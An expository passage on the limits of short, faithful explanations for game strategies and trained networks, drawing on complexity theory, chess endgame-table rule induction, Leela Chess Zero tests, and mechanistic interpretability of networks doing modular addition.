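This would be a major simplification. Written out directly, a forced win means that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on for a possibly exponential number of turns. Most complexity theorists believe that two steps can't replace all of these turns, but no one has proved it yet.

Meyer's theorem covers neural networks because a network is a kind of circuit. Its multiplications and additions use numbers with a limited number of digits, so each takes a limited number of gates. If the number of weights grows polynomially with the size of the board, so does the size of the circuit. The theorem applies however the weights were found, so more training can't avoid it. It also covers rule lists and decision trees of polynomial size, and networks combined with a search through a polynomial number of positions.

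| Game of growing size | Class | One fast way to tell who wins, for all sizes | A polynomial-size circuit for each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim | P | exists | exists |
| Hex | PSPACE-complete | only if P = PSPACE | only if PSPACE collapses to the second level |
| Chess, checkers, Go with the basic ko rule | EXPTIME-complete | impossible | only if EXPTIME collapses to the second level |

None of this settles what is possible on a 19 by 19 Go board, because "polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the length of the rules grows with the size of the board. Short perfect rules might exist for this one size even if the rules for larger boards become unmanageable. A polynomial bound wouldn't guarantee short rules either, since a circuit with n¹⁰⁰ gates would have about 10¹²⁸ of them for n = 19.

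The theorems also concern the worst case. The positions produced by a reduction are artificial, and players would never reach them. A set of rules could fail on all of them and still be right in every position from ordinary games. The theorems also rule out only short rules that judge every position correctly. A network that misjudges one position in a million may be stronger than any human player, and no hardness result rules out short rules that play equally well.

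### Must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

Theorems about explanation deal with a trained system, not with the game it plays. Rao represents an AI system as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. The complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. According to Rao's "complexity gap theorem", if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, g and f differ on at least one input.

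The proof is by contradiction. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the program for g would also be a program for f. That is impossible, because the program for g is shorter than the shortest program for f. The theorem therefore follows directly from the definition, and the constant is unnecessary.

An explanation much shorter than a network's weights can still be entirely correct. K(f) depends only on what the network does, and the weights may be a much longer description of that than necessary. If a network with a million weights had learned to play Nim perfectly, Bouton's rule would describe its moves completely and correctly. This would not contradict Rao's theorem, because K(f) would be small. Using the theorem to reject a proposed explanation would require knowing that K(f) is large, and nobody can prove that K(f) exceeds Chaitin's limit for a specific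 function.

A single wrong answer may also be harmless. Rao tries to show that a simpler explanation must have a positive average error, but the argument fails if some inputs never occur. For example, a network for noughts and crosses might give irregular answers on boards with five Xs and no Os. A short rule that ignores these boards could match the network in every position that can arise, and its average error in actual play would then be zero. Rao's proof addresses this case by arguing that one could reconstruct f from the simpler rule plus a list of corrections, but that list might be very long.

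Rao's other results are about smooth functions, whose outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. One can approximate such a function of d variables to within δ by dividing the input space into a grid and storing one value per cell, which takes on the order of (L/δ)^d cells. If L/δ is 10, a function of two variables needs about 100 cells and a function of ten needs about 10 billion. Rao concludes that the complexity of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

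The grid shows only that a long description is sufficient. Rao also gives a lower bound meant to show that it is necessary, but solving that bound for the length gives roughly d × log₂(L/δ), which is only 33 bits for ten variables. The bound also cannot hold for every smooth function, since a constant function is smooth and has a very short exact description. In 1959, Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov showed that some smooth functions do need about (L/δ)^d bits. They proved this by counting, so their result has the same limitation as the count of yes-or-no tasks.

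### A lower limit on faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove something that doesn't follow from the definitions alone. They consider an AI system that assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each output y for a given input x. An explanation of its behaviour on x is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate all of these probabilities from it, to any desired precision. Their inequality is:

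E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L·|e_X| + 2 log(L·|e_X| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

X is an input, Y is its correct output, and E is the average over such pairs. The first term is the logarithm of the perplexity, which is higher when the system assigns a lower probability to the correct output. In the second term, |e_X| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation for input X, and L is the largest number of bits needed for one character (7 for plain English text). C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X. The constant c depends on the programming language and the program that interprets explanations, but not on the AI system.

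The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. A program can calculate the system's probabilities from the explanation, then use a code that gives likely outputs short code words, so the correct output y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. Together, the explanation, the code word and a fixed decoding program form a program that prints y given x. The length of the shortest such program is C(y|x), so the lengths of the explanation and the code word must add up to at least C(y|x), apart from the small logarithmic term and the constant.

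Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't go together: a complex environment, a system that performs well, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the system. They treat shortness as necessary for interpretability. A network's weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but even a small language model with a billion weights takes up 16 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading day and night would finish about 4 billion bits a year.

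The strength of the conclusion depends on what counts as performing well. Researchers usually report a language model's perplexity per token (a word or part of a word), but Suzuki and Wang use the perplexity of the whole output. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8 per token, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. That is 3 bits per token, or 3,000 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens. If about 3 bits per token are truly unpredictable, the text's complexity will also be around 3,000 bits. The first term then accounts for the whole right-hand side, and the explanation can be arbitrarily short.

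So an explanation has to be long only to the extent that the correct output is complex and the system still predicts it. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the inequality would give no limit on explanations if entropy, the average unpredictability of the output, replaced complexity. They show that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, using an example with only one possible output, a long string with no pattern. This output is certain, so its entropy is zero, but a system that always produces it must contain the string in some form, and so must a completely faithful explanation.

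For a single move in Go, the inequality sets practically no minimum length for an explanation. The board has 361 points and a player may also pass, so 9 bits are enough to name any move, and the right-hand side is at most about 9 bits plus constants. In the proof, c is negative and includes the length of the decoding program, which is probably much more than 9 bits. If so, an explanation of length zero would satisfy the inequality. The definition of faithfulness is also easy to meet. If a network always plays D4 in a certain position, "D4" is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour there, though it gives no reason for the move.

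The limit can be substantial for long texts. Suppose a language model can recite an encyclopedia article of 50,000 characters when given the title. At roughly one bit per character, an estimate for English that goes back to Shannon, the article has a complexity of about 50,000 bits. The model gives each word a probability close to one, so the first term is close to zero, and the explanation must contain almost all of these bits. It therefore needs about 7,100 characters, which take six or seven minutes to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume.

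An explanation of the whole model has to cover every title. Applying the inequality to a single output made up of a million such articles shows that the explanation needs about 50 billion bits, which would take more than 12 years of continuous reading. The same step does not show that perfect play at Go needs a long explanation, because minimax is a short program that prints the correct moves for all positions, even though that output would be far longer than the articles.

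It is an assumption that ordinary language tasks are complex in the required sense. Suzuki and Wang write that there is little hope of calculating the right-hand side for a realistic environment. If someone found a short program that wrote good text, the obstacle would disappear. They hypothesize that this won't happen, since nobody had produced good text by machine before large language models.

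### A short description that explains nothing

The short recipe behind a self-play network such as AlphaZero also counts as an explanation of it. If the recipe includes the random seed, the number from which the training program generates its random choices, anyone who runs it on a machine that carries out the same operations in the same order will end up with exactly the same weights. The recipe is therefore completely faithful, blunders included, and it may be thousands of times shorter than the weights. (A network trained on photographs or human writing has no such short recipe as far as anyone knows, because the recipe would have to include the training data.)

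But someone who reads the training program learns nothing about why the network chooses one move over another. They would have to repeat the training even to find out which move it chooses. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero's training for Go took 13 days, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. Neither Rao nor Suzuki and Wang limit how long an explanation may take to give an answer, so the training program would count as an excellent explanation by their definitions. Suzuki and Wang name limits on running time as a subject for future work.

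Leonid Levin proposed a measure in the 1970s that charges for time as well as length. A program's cost is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, and the complexity of an object is the lowest cost of any program that produces it:

Kt(x) = min{|p| + log₂ t : program p produces x in t steps}

Levin's measure gives running time far too little weight for the present purpose, because each doubling adds only one bit. A training run of 10²⁴ steps adds just 80 bits, and even a search through Shannon's 10¹²⁰ chess variations adds about 400, the equivalent of 50 characters of text. Minimax is therefore still an excellent description of perfect chess by this measure. Levin designed it for a different problem, estimating how long it takes to find a program by trying all the candidates, where each additional bit of length doubles the work.

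A fixed time limit works better. The measure is then the length of the shortest program that names a move in any position within t steps. If t is a billion, minimax for chess is too slow. A dictionary of all positions is fast enough but astronomically long. A trained network is also a fast enough description of its own play, but that description has to include its weights. For a person at the board, t may be only a few hundred steps, and of the strategies discussed so far, only those such as Bouton's rule or the reply in the same column are both short and fast enough.

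Charles Bennett's logical depth, introduced in 1988, measures the time separately. It is roughly the running time of the fastest program among those that produce an object and are at most a few bits longer than the shortest one. A string of random digits is shallow, because its shortest program just prints it. A million repetitions of "01" are shallow too. An object is deep if short programs can produce it but all of them take a long time to run. The complete table of perfect chess results is probably deep, and so are the weights of a self-play network, although proving either would require a lower bound on the time needed to compute one specific object. Depth distinguishes such a table from an equally large collection of unrelated facts, which would have no short description.

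With a time limit, the length of the shortest program becomes computable in principle. One can run every program of up to k bits on every input and check the answers, stopping each run after t steps so that none goes on forever. In practice this is feasible only for tiny programs, because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of just 1,000 bits, or 125 characters.

Even short, fast rules may be impossible to find. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret seed of, say, a few hundred bits into a very long string. Anyone who knows the seed can produce the string quickly, so its complexity is low even with a time limit. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer who has only polynomial time and doesn't know the seed, the string is almost as unpredictable as a truly random one and contains almost no structure the observer could learn. No one has proved that such generators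 exist, though much of modern cryptography assumes they do. Training a network on the string wouldn't reveal the rule either, because training is subject to the same time limit.

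## What happened when people tried to turn perfect chess endgame tables into rules?

Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, but not from the starting position. The resulting endgame tables let researchers check any proposed rule against every one of these positions, and so test directly whether perfect play can be put into words.

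### Working backwards from checkmate

To build the table for king and rook against king, a program starts with all the positions in which Black is checkmated. Any position from which White can move to one of these is a win in one. The program then looks for positions in which Black has legal moves but all of them lead to a win in one. If White can move to such a position, White wins in two. The program repeats these steps until it finds nothing new, and the positions left over are draws. A capture or a promotion turns one ending into another, so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

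Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by several dozen. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) gives the size of the seven-piece tables that existed then as over a hundred terabytes. The later, free Syzygy tables take up about 18 terabytes for seven pieces, partly because they don't record the distance to mate.

The longest forced wins also grow quickly as pieces are added. King and rook against king never takes more than 16 moves, and king, bishop and knight against king never more than 33. With six pieces the longest win takes 262 moves, and with seven, 549. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so many of the longest wins would be draws in a real game.

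The tables also show how incomplete people's rules are. Anderson and colleagues took positions with at most six pieces from real games and counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result that perfect play would give. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by leading tournament players. Even the best players made a fair number of blunders. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

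### King and pawn against king

With a king and pawn against a lone king, White wins by promoting the pawn safely. Textbooks give a simple rule for a pawn that advances without help from its king. The black king catches the pawn if it can step into an imaginary square whose side runs from the pawn to the last rank. Other rules identify "critical squares" in front of the pawn, from which the white king can escort it to promotion.

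A person can learn this ending from a few such rules and a dozen examples, but a programmer needs more than that to program it. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, reviews several attempts. A 1975 program that relied on search judged about 98 per cent of positions correctly. Max Bramer wrote about 20 rules that found White's best move from any position. Don Beal's 48 rules told wins from draws correctly and very fast, but Shapiro calls them completely opaque to human inspection. Even king and rook against king was hard to program. Zuidema eventually wrote a program that played it without search, and described the difficulty as a nuisance of exceptions.

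Beal's rules suggest that a short set of rules isn't necessarily readable. All 48 were correct and they fit on a few pages, but a chess player learned nothing from them.

### Quinlan's decision trees

In the late 1970s Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, tried to get a program to write the rules for the endgame of rook against knight. In the simplest version of the task, Black is to move, and the program has to determine whether White can checkmate or win the knight on the next move, whatever Black does. According to Michie (1982), chess masters recognise these patterns easily, but programming them by hand was effectively impossible.

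Quinlan's program, ID3, builds a decision tree from examples whose answers are known. It picks the test that best separates the wins from the rest, divides the examples by it, and repeats this within each group until every group has a single answer. To save work, it builds the first tree from a small sample, checks that tree against all the other examples, adds some of those the tree gets wrong to the sample, and builds a new tree.

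The program couldn't invent the tests, so Quinlan had to supply them, and finding good ones took most of the effort. According to Michie, the tests reduced well over a million positions to 428 different combinations of results. The trees classified all the positions correctly, and Shapiro reports that they ran five times as fast as the best program written by a person. But a tree for a slightly deeper version of the task had well over a hundred nodes, and chess experts couldn't follow it.

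### Shapiro's structured induction

Shapiro, working in Edinburgh, tried to make ID3's output understandable to people. He had an expert divide the problem into smaller ones, each with a name that made sense to a chess player. ID3 then built a small tree for each part, and another tree combined their answers.

The endgame of king and pawn against king, with Black to move, had 83,622 positions. One decision tree determined whether the pawn could promote without being caught, another handled pawns on the edge of the board, and three more covered the remaining pawns according to how far they had advanced. Within each tree, each test either classified the position or led to the next test, as in a rule list. The six trees had about 80 nodes in total and classified every position correctly.

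The division into parts nearly failed on a small class of positions. In Shapiro's example, Black can keep the white king from reaching its winning post by moving the black king to h6, and can stop the pawn from running by moving the black king to g6, g7 or g8, but no single move does both. Each small tree correctly classified its own plan as stoppable, but White was winning. Shapiro had to add a special test for such interference between plans. Allis had the same problem in Connect Four, when two of his rules required replies to the same move.

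His harder experiment was king and pawn against king and rook, with the white pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and White to move. Shapiro found no treatment of it in the chess books he consulted. Gaines (1995) gives the totals as 129,825 wins among 209,718 positions. No table was available at first, so experts provided examples and their outcomes. The top-level idea was that White is about to get a queen, and so can fail to win only if Black has a way to cause delay. The subproblems were the different kinds of delay:

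- Black's rook can attack the white king and the new queen at once, or can prepare to do so.
- White is in check and has to deal with that first.
- White's own king is standing on the promotion square.
- Black is threatening checkmate.

The first version of the rules took four weeks and 101 examples. Shapiro later checked it against a table and found that it was 99.1 per cent correct, with 1,918 errors. Over six more weeks, Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied further examples chosen to expose faults in the rules, which reduced the errors to 15. Once Shapiro had the table, he removed those 15 in under two hours. The finished rules consist of nine trees with 108 nodes in all, and no tree uses more than seven tests.

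For comparison, Shapiro gave ID3 all the basic tests at once, without the division into subproblems. It produced 50 trees, all completely correct, with an average of 96 nodes. These unreadable trees were slightly smaller than the readable ones and took about 15 per cent less computation to run. The difference in readability came from how the trees were arranged, which a measure of description length wouldn't have detected.

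People supplied most of that arrangement. When Shapiro gave ID3 only the 61 examples that had been enough to produce the structured rules, without the structure itself, its trees were right about 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent for answering "won" every time. Shapiro estimated that the experts' division of the problem accounted for 84 per cent of the information in the solution, though he granted that part of this figure may reflect how ID3 handles many tests at once.

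The 108 nodes also leave out most of the description. A node may hold a test such as "can the rook be captured safely?", which a chess player understands immediately but somebody had to define for the computer. The 36 basic tests took an average of about 15 statements of program code each, or over 500 in total. A reader who knows chess already knows most of these definitions, just as a player who knows what a fork is can use the eight rules for noughts and crosses.

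### The human window

Donald Michie, who led the project in Edinburgh, used the term "human window" for the range of descriptions that are small enough for people to remember and quick enough for them to apply. The table falls outside this window because it is far too large to remember, although using it takes almost no calculation. Minimax is easy to memorise, but it also falls outside because nobody can carry it out in their head.

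Shapiro's working definition was stricter, requiring that a person be able to understand the rules and also check them mentally on any given position. He concluded from his experiments that people could do this with a chain of up to about seven tests. Colleagues built that limit into a programming language so that it could not express less readable rules.

The evidence that people could use Shapiro's rules is weaker than the evidence that the rules were correct. Kopec compared three styles of automatic explanation and preferred the shortest, but he had helped to make the rules. Shapiro turned the rules into a manual and argued that it could be used for teaching, which is weaker evidence than watching a new player learn from it. Gaines is more sceptical. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, he argues that both trees and rules are generally difficult to understand on substantial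 problems. He reconstructed Shapiro's solution as general conclusions with exceptions attached.

### Knowing who wins and knowing how to win

Shapiro's rules classify positions by whether they are won. That would be enough in Connect Four, where the board fills up, but in chess a player could move a rook back and forth forever without spoiling the win, so the player also needs a way to measure progress. King and rook against king, for example, is won from nearly every position with White to move, so even a perfect classifier would be of almost no help in playing it.

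A table gives the number of moves to mate, but people have found it very hard to learn from. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook defended by Ken Thompson's table. He had 50 moves to win the rook, in a position where perfect play needed 31, and he failed. After studying the ending for a couple of weeks, he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

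Two bishops against a knight is much harder. For over a century players believed that Black could draw by setting up a defence that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published in 1851. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight. John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, spent a year trying to master this ending with the table's help, but he still failed to win many positions that the table listed as wins.

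Roycroft could look up the best move in any position and the number of moves still to go, but not the purpose of the move. For long stretches of the win, a chess player would see nothing they recognised as progress, yet an inaccurate move can let Black back into the old defence. A player can memorise some of these sequences, but needs a concept to connect them with positions that look different. Existing chess vocabulary had no such concepts, because nobody knew until 1983 that the win existed.

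### Ten goals for bishop and knight

In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) aimed for a program that reaches its goals reliably, as a human expert does, instead of one that reproduces the table's moves. The program did not have to reach them as fast as possible. Their method automatically divides an ending into stages with different objectives and learns a separate evaluation function for each stage, which the program uses in a minimax search. They applied this to endings such as king and rook against king.

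In 2009 Matej Guid and Martin Možina joined them to work on mating with bishop and knight against a lone king. This is the hardest of the elementary mates, and even strong players sometimes fail at it. White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so Black heads for one of the other two.

A chess expert and a learning program with access to the table worked out the rules together. The program found a position that its current rules handled badly and showed it to the expert, who explained in ordinary chess terms what White should try to achieve there and why. The program then searched for counterexamples, positions where the same advice applied but achieving the goal brought White no closer to mate. The expert could then narrow the advice or introduce a concept that the program didn't yet have. Experts are known to be bad at writing down everything they know, but here the expert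 only had to explain one position at a time and repair the explanation when it failed.

Each rule gives a goal and the conditions for pursuing it. The finished strategy has ten goals in order of priority, plus a default. The first is checkmate, and the second is to get the knight ready for the mate. The goals below these are to confine the black king near the correct corner, keep it away from the wrong one and drive it to the edge. Near the bottom are the goals of bringing up the white king and then the knight. If White can achieve none of the ten, the default is to keep the kings close together.

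This is a rule list like the one for noughts and crosses, but the player still needs to do a shallow search to apply it. A noughts and crosses player can see at a glance whether the centre square is empty, while a chess player has to look a few moves ahead and consider Black's replies to find out whether White can force the black king into a smaller area. The player does, however, know what to search for.

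Following the goals takes more moves than perfect play, but perfect play never takes more than 33 moves and the rules of chess allow 50. Even from the worst starting position, a player can waste 17 moves and still give mate in time. Chess teachers who reviewed the written instructions considered them suitable for teaching. Their opinion is better evidence of readability than the researchers' own, though a trial with pupils would have been stronger evidence.

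### Parity in Dou Shou Qi

Dou Shou Qi, or Jungle, is a Chinese game played on a board of nine rows and seven columns. Each player has eight animals of different strengths and tries to get one of them into the opponent's den. A piece can capture another of equal or lower strength, with some exceptions. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (van Rijn and Vis, 2016) built endgame tables for up to four pieces. The tables cover 9.7 billion positions with four pieces, and the longest forced win in them takes 117 moves.

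For the 160,068 positions with two pieces, van Rijn and Vis replaced the tables with decision trees that made no mistakes. The trees used a few readable tests, such as which player is closer to the opposing den and whether the other can block the way. One tree, for a tiger or lion against an elephant, gets 16 positions wrong, and they present it as an example of accepting a few errors for simplicity.

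If both sides have the same animal, the outcome depends largely on whether the number of steps between the two pieces is odd or even. Either piece can capture the other, so neither player wants to move next to the other's piece. An ordinary move changes the distance by one, so if the distance is even on one of White's turns, it is even on all of them, and the same player always has to give way. As in Nim, a short rule is possible because a property stays the same after every exchange of moves. Tigers and lions can leap the length of a river, moving four squares at once, which breaks the pattern, and the trees for them are more complicated.

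Van Rijn and Vis left trees for three and four pieces to future work, so their success covers only the easiest 160,068 of nearly ten billion positions.

### Leela Chess Zero against the tables

A trained network can also take the place of a table. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the value of the position, and a search uses both to examine the more promising moves. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested it on three- and four-piece endings. They used every position in which a player could make a mistake, meaning a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested two networks, an early version with little training and the strongest of its series at the time. Each played without search and with a search of 400 simulations per move.

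| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, weak network | Weak, with search | Strong network | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
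| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Over these six endings, the weak network chose a wrong move in 10 per cent of positions without search and 0.8 per cent with it. The strong network chose a wrong move in about one position in 430 without search and one in 29,000 with it. With three pieces and no search, the strong network made no mistakes when White had a queen or a rook, and five when White had a pawn, all of which search removed.

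In queen against rook, the strong network made more errors in positions whose distance from the end of the game was rare, perhaps because it had seldom seen such positions in training. Only 3.4 per cent of the positions in that ending are draws, and without search the network made mistakes in 2 per cent of those draws. With search, it made mistakes only in positions where the win, or the defeat that a losing move would lead to, was many moves away.

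The network's errors could also mislead the search for a long time. In one position the white king had two winning moves, but the network ranked a third move, which only drew, above both and overrated the resulting position. The search settled on a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations, 30 times the number used in the main test.

These figures measure only whether a move preserves the theoretical result, so a program could score perfectly without ever winning. Haque and colleagues ask how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule. The network shows that a machine can approximate the tables compactly, but it is not a set of rules and doesn't show what the approximation consists of.

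### What made rules possible

The bishop-and-knight strategy could be short because it doesn't require the fastest win. The fastest move often depends on small details that make a difference of only a move or two, and rules for finding it would need an exception for each detail. A player who only has to make steady progress can choose from several moves in most positions, and a single goal can cover them all. Roycroft's ending allows less freedom, since a slightly inaccurate move can undo much of White's progress.

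Giving up a little accuracy also makes the rules shorter and quicker to write. When Shapiro dropped two tests for special cases from the tree for a running pawn, the tree shrank from 17 nodes to 13 and was still right in 99.998 per cent of the positions it covered. In the pawn-against-rook ending, removing the last 0.9 per cent of errors took longer than writing the first version.

The successful projects also depended on people to supply concepts. A table contains only positions and results, and "the king is cut off" or "Black can cause a delay" appears nowhere in it. ID3 could put such concepts in order and find out where they failed, but it couldn't think of them, and without an expert's structure it arranged even good ones unreadably. (Later researchers have looked for new concepts inside chess networks instead.)

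Finally, the rules still require the player to look some moves ahead, whereas Bouton's rule for Nim requires no search. Eliminating the shallow search from the bishop-and-knight strategy would require listing every arrangement in which White can force each goal, and that list would be much longer than the strategy itself.

None of these successes involves more than four pieces. Shapiro proposed an ending with only five, rook and pawn against rook, as the next challenge. Roycroft told him that the greatest experts could neither put this ending into words nor judge its positions reliably.

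## When a network learns a small exact task, does it learn the short rule?

People already know short, exact rules for tasks such as adding two numbers or listing the legal moves in a board game, so a researcher can train a network on one of these tasks and look inside the network for the rule. Some networks use a short method, though not the one people use. Others get almost every case right with a large collection of partial rules. Some networks trained on the game Nim have failed to learn the rule, even though it fits in a sentence.

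### Addition on a clock face

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this addition. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns each input symbol into a list of numbers. Its attention layers combine the lists of different symbols, and ordinary layers of neurons process the result. The network in this study had one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons, with more than 220,000 weights in all.

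The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but still did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking" and first reported it in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The coordinates of that point are cos(wa) and sin(wa). From the coordinates for a and b, the network gets those for the sum by two identities from school trigonometry:

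cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer always scores highest. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle has the same effect.

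On an ordinary 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. To add 8 and 7, the network would start from the angles 240° and 210°. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which are the coordinates of 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring points are so close that the best wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by adding the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

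To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct answer. Guessing at random among the 113 possible answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
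| Keep only the part of the neurons' output that carries the five waves | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove that part and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove all other waves from the final scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the waves described in the account makes the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else improves it. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The network and the formula both have losses too low for either to get any unseen pair wrong. The formula therefore matches the network's answers exactly but only approximates its scores.

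The network built this method long before its test results improved. By about 1,400 passes it had memorised the training pairs. Between then and pass 9,400, removing the five waves did more and more harm to its answers on those pairs, so it was already relying on the waves. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when the memorised part faded. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised.

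Later studies found the same waves in other settings. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found them in a network that adds four numbers modulo 31. It also reports that the delay before generalisation became less marked as the number of inputs rose from two to five. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator that receives pictures of the numbers and has to produce a picture of the answer. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the network's architecture to leave less room for memorising, with the aim of skipping that phase. It also covers multiplication modulo 113, which can be turned into addition because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents.

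### A different method for the same sums

Even a task this simple doesn't determine the method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock and found that some networks use another, which they called the Pizza. It also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the points for a and b:

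midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint always lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 8 and 7 is at 225°, and doubling this gives 450°, the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network only has to identify the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like pizza slices.

This fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 2 and the midpoint of 7 and 1 are both the centre, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles, with different pairs nearly opposite on each. When Zhong and colleagues cut one Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4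 per cent.

The Clock requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned method switched abruptly between the two. Some networks used neither method, and others ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

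One method could easily be mistaken for the other. In the Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variation in the scores for each circle, while the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent. If nobody had tried the Pizza formula, the Clock formula might have looked fairly successful. The answers alone can't show which method a network uses, because any two networks that always add correctly give the same answers.

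### Turning small networks into Python

Working out these methods by hand took a lot of effort. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the work with a program called MIPS. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers, called the hidden state, after each item.

MIPS looks for the smallest network that does a task with 100 per cent accuracy, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. Next it collects the network's hidden states. If these form tight clusters or lie on a regular grid, MIPS can replace each one with a few bits or whole numbers. It then writes the network as a table of which state follows which and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

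For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which two bits can represent. In the resulting Python program, one bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. Each step adds the two input digits and the old carry. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1s, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. This is the method children learn at school, in binary. Michaud and colleagues also used separate verification software to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which testing the original network could not have shown.

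MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed 13 of the tasks MIPS solved. This comparison is now outdated. Many of the tasks MIPS solved were very simple. Seven required returning the current item or an earlier one, and another seven required adding up some or all of the numbers so far.

Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures involved networks that had learned their task. In the failures they analysed, the hidden state didn't reduce cleanly to bits or whole numbers. In some networks the states were almost on a grid, but noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula fitted it, even where a person could see the pattern. Others, such as those that output the most frequent number so far,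 stored information in continuous quantities. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8, though the short rule is the same for all of them.

Even a correct program could be hard to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplifying steps produced a program full of constants such as 198, 483 and −187. With those steps, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them up.

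### Othello as a collection of partial rules

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from random games of Othello to predict legal next moves, whether good or bad. The short rule is that a move is legal if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs. But the network is never given the board, so it has to infer where each player's discs are from the list of moves.

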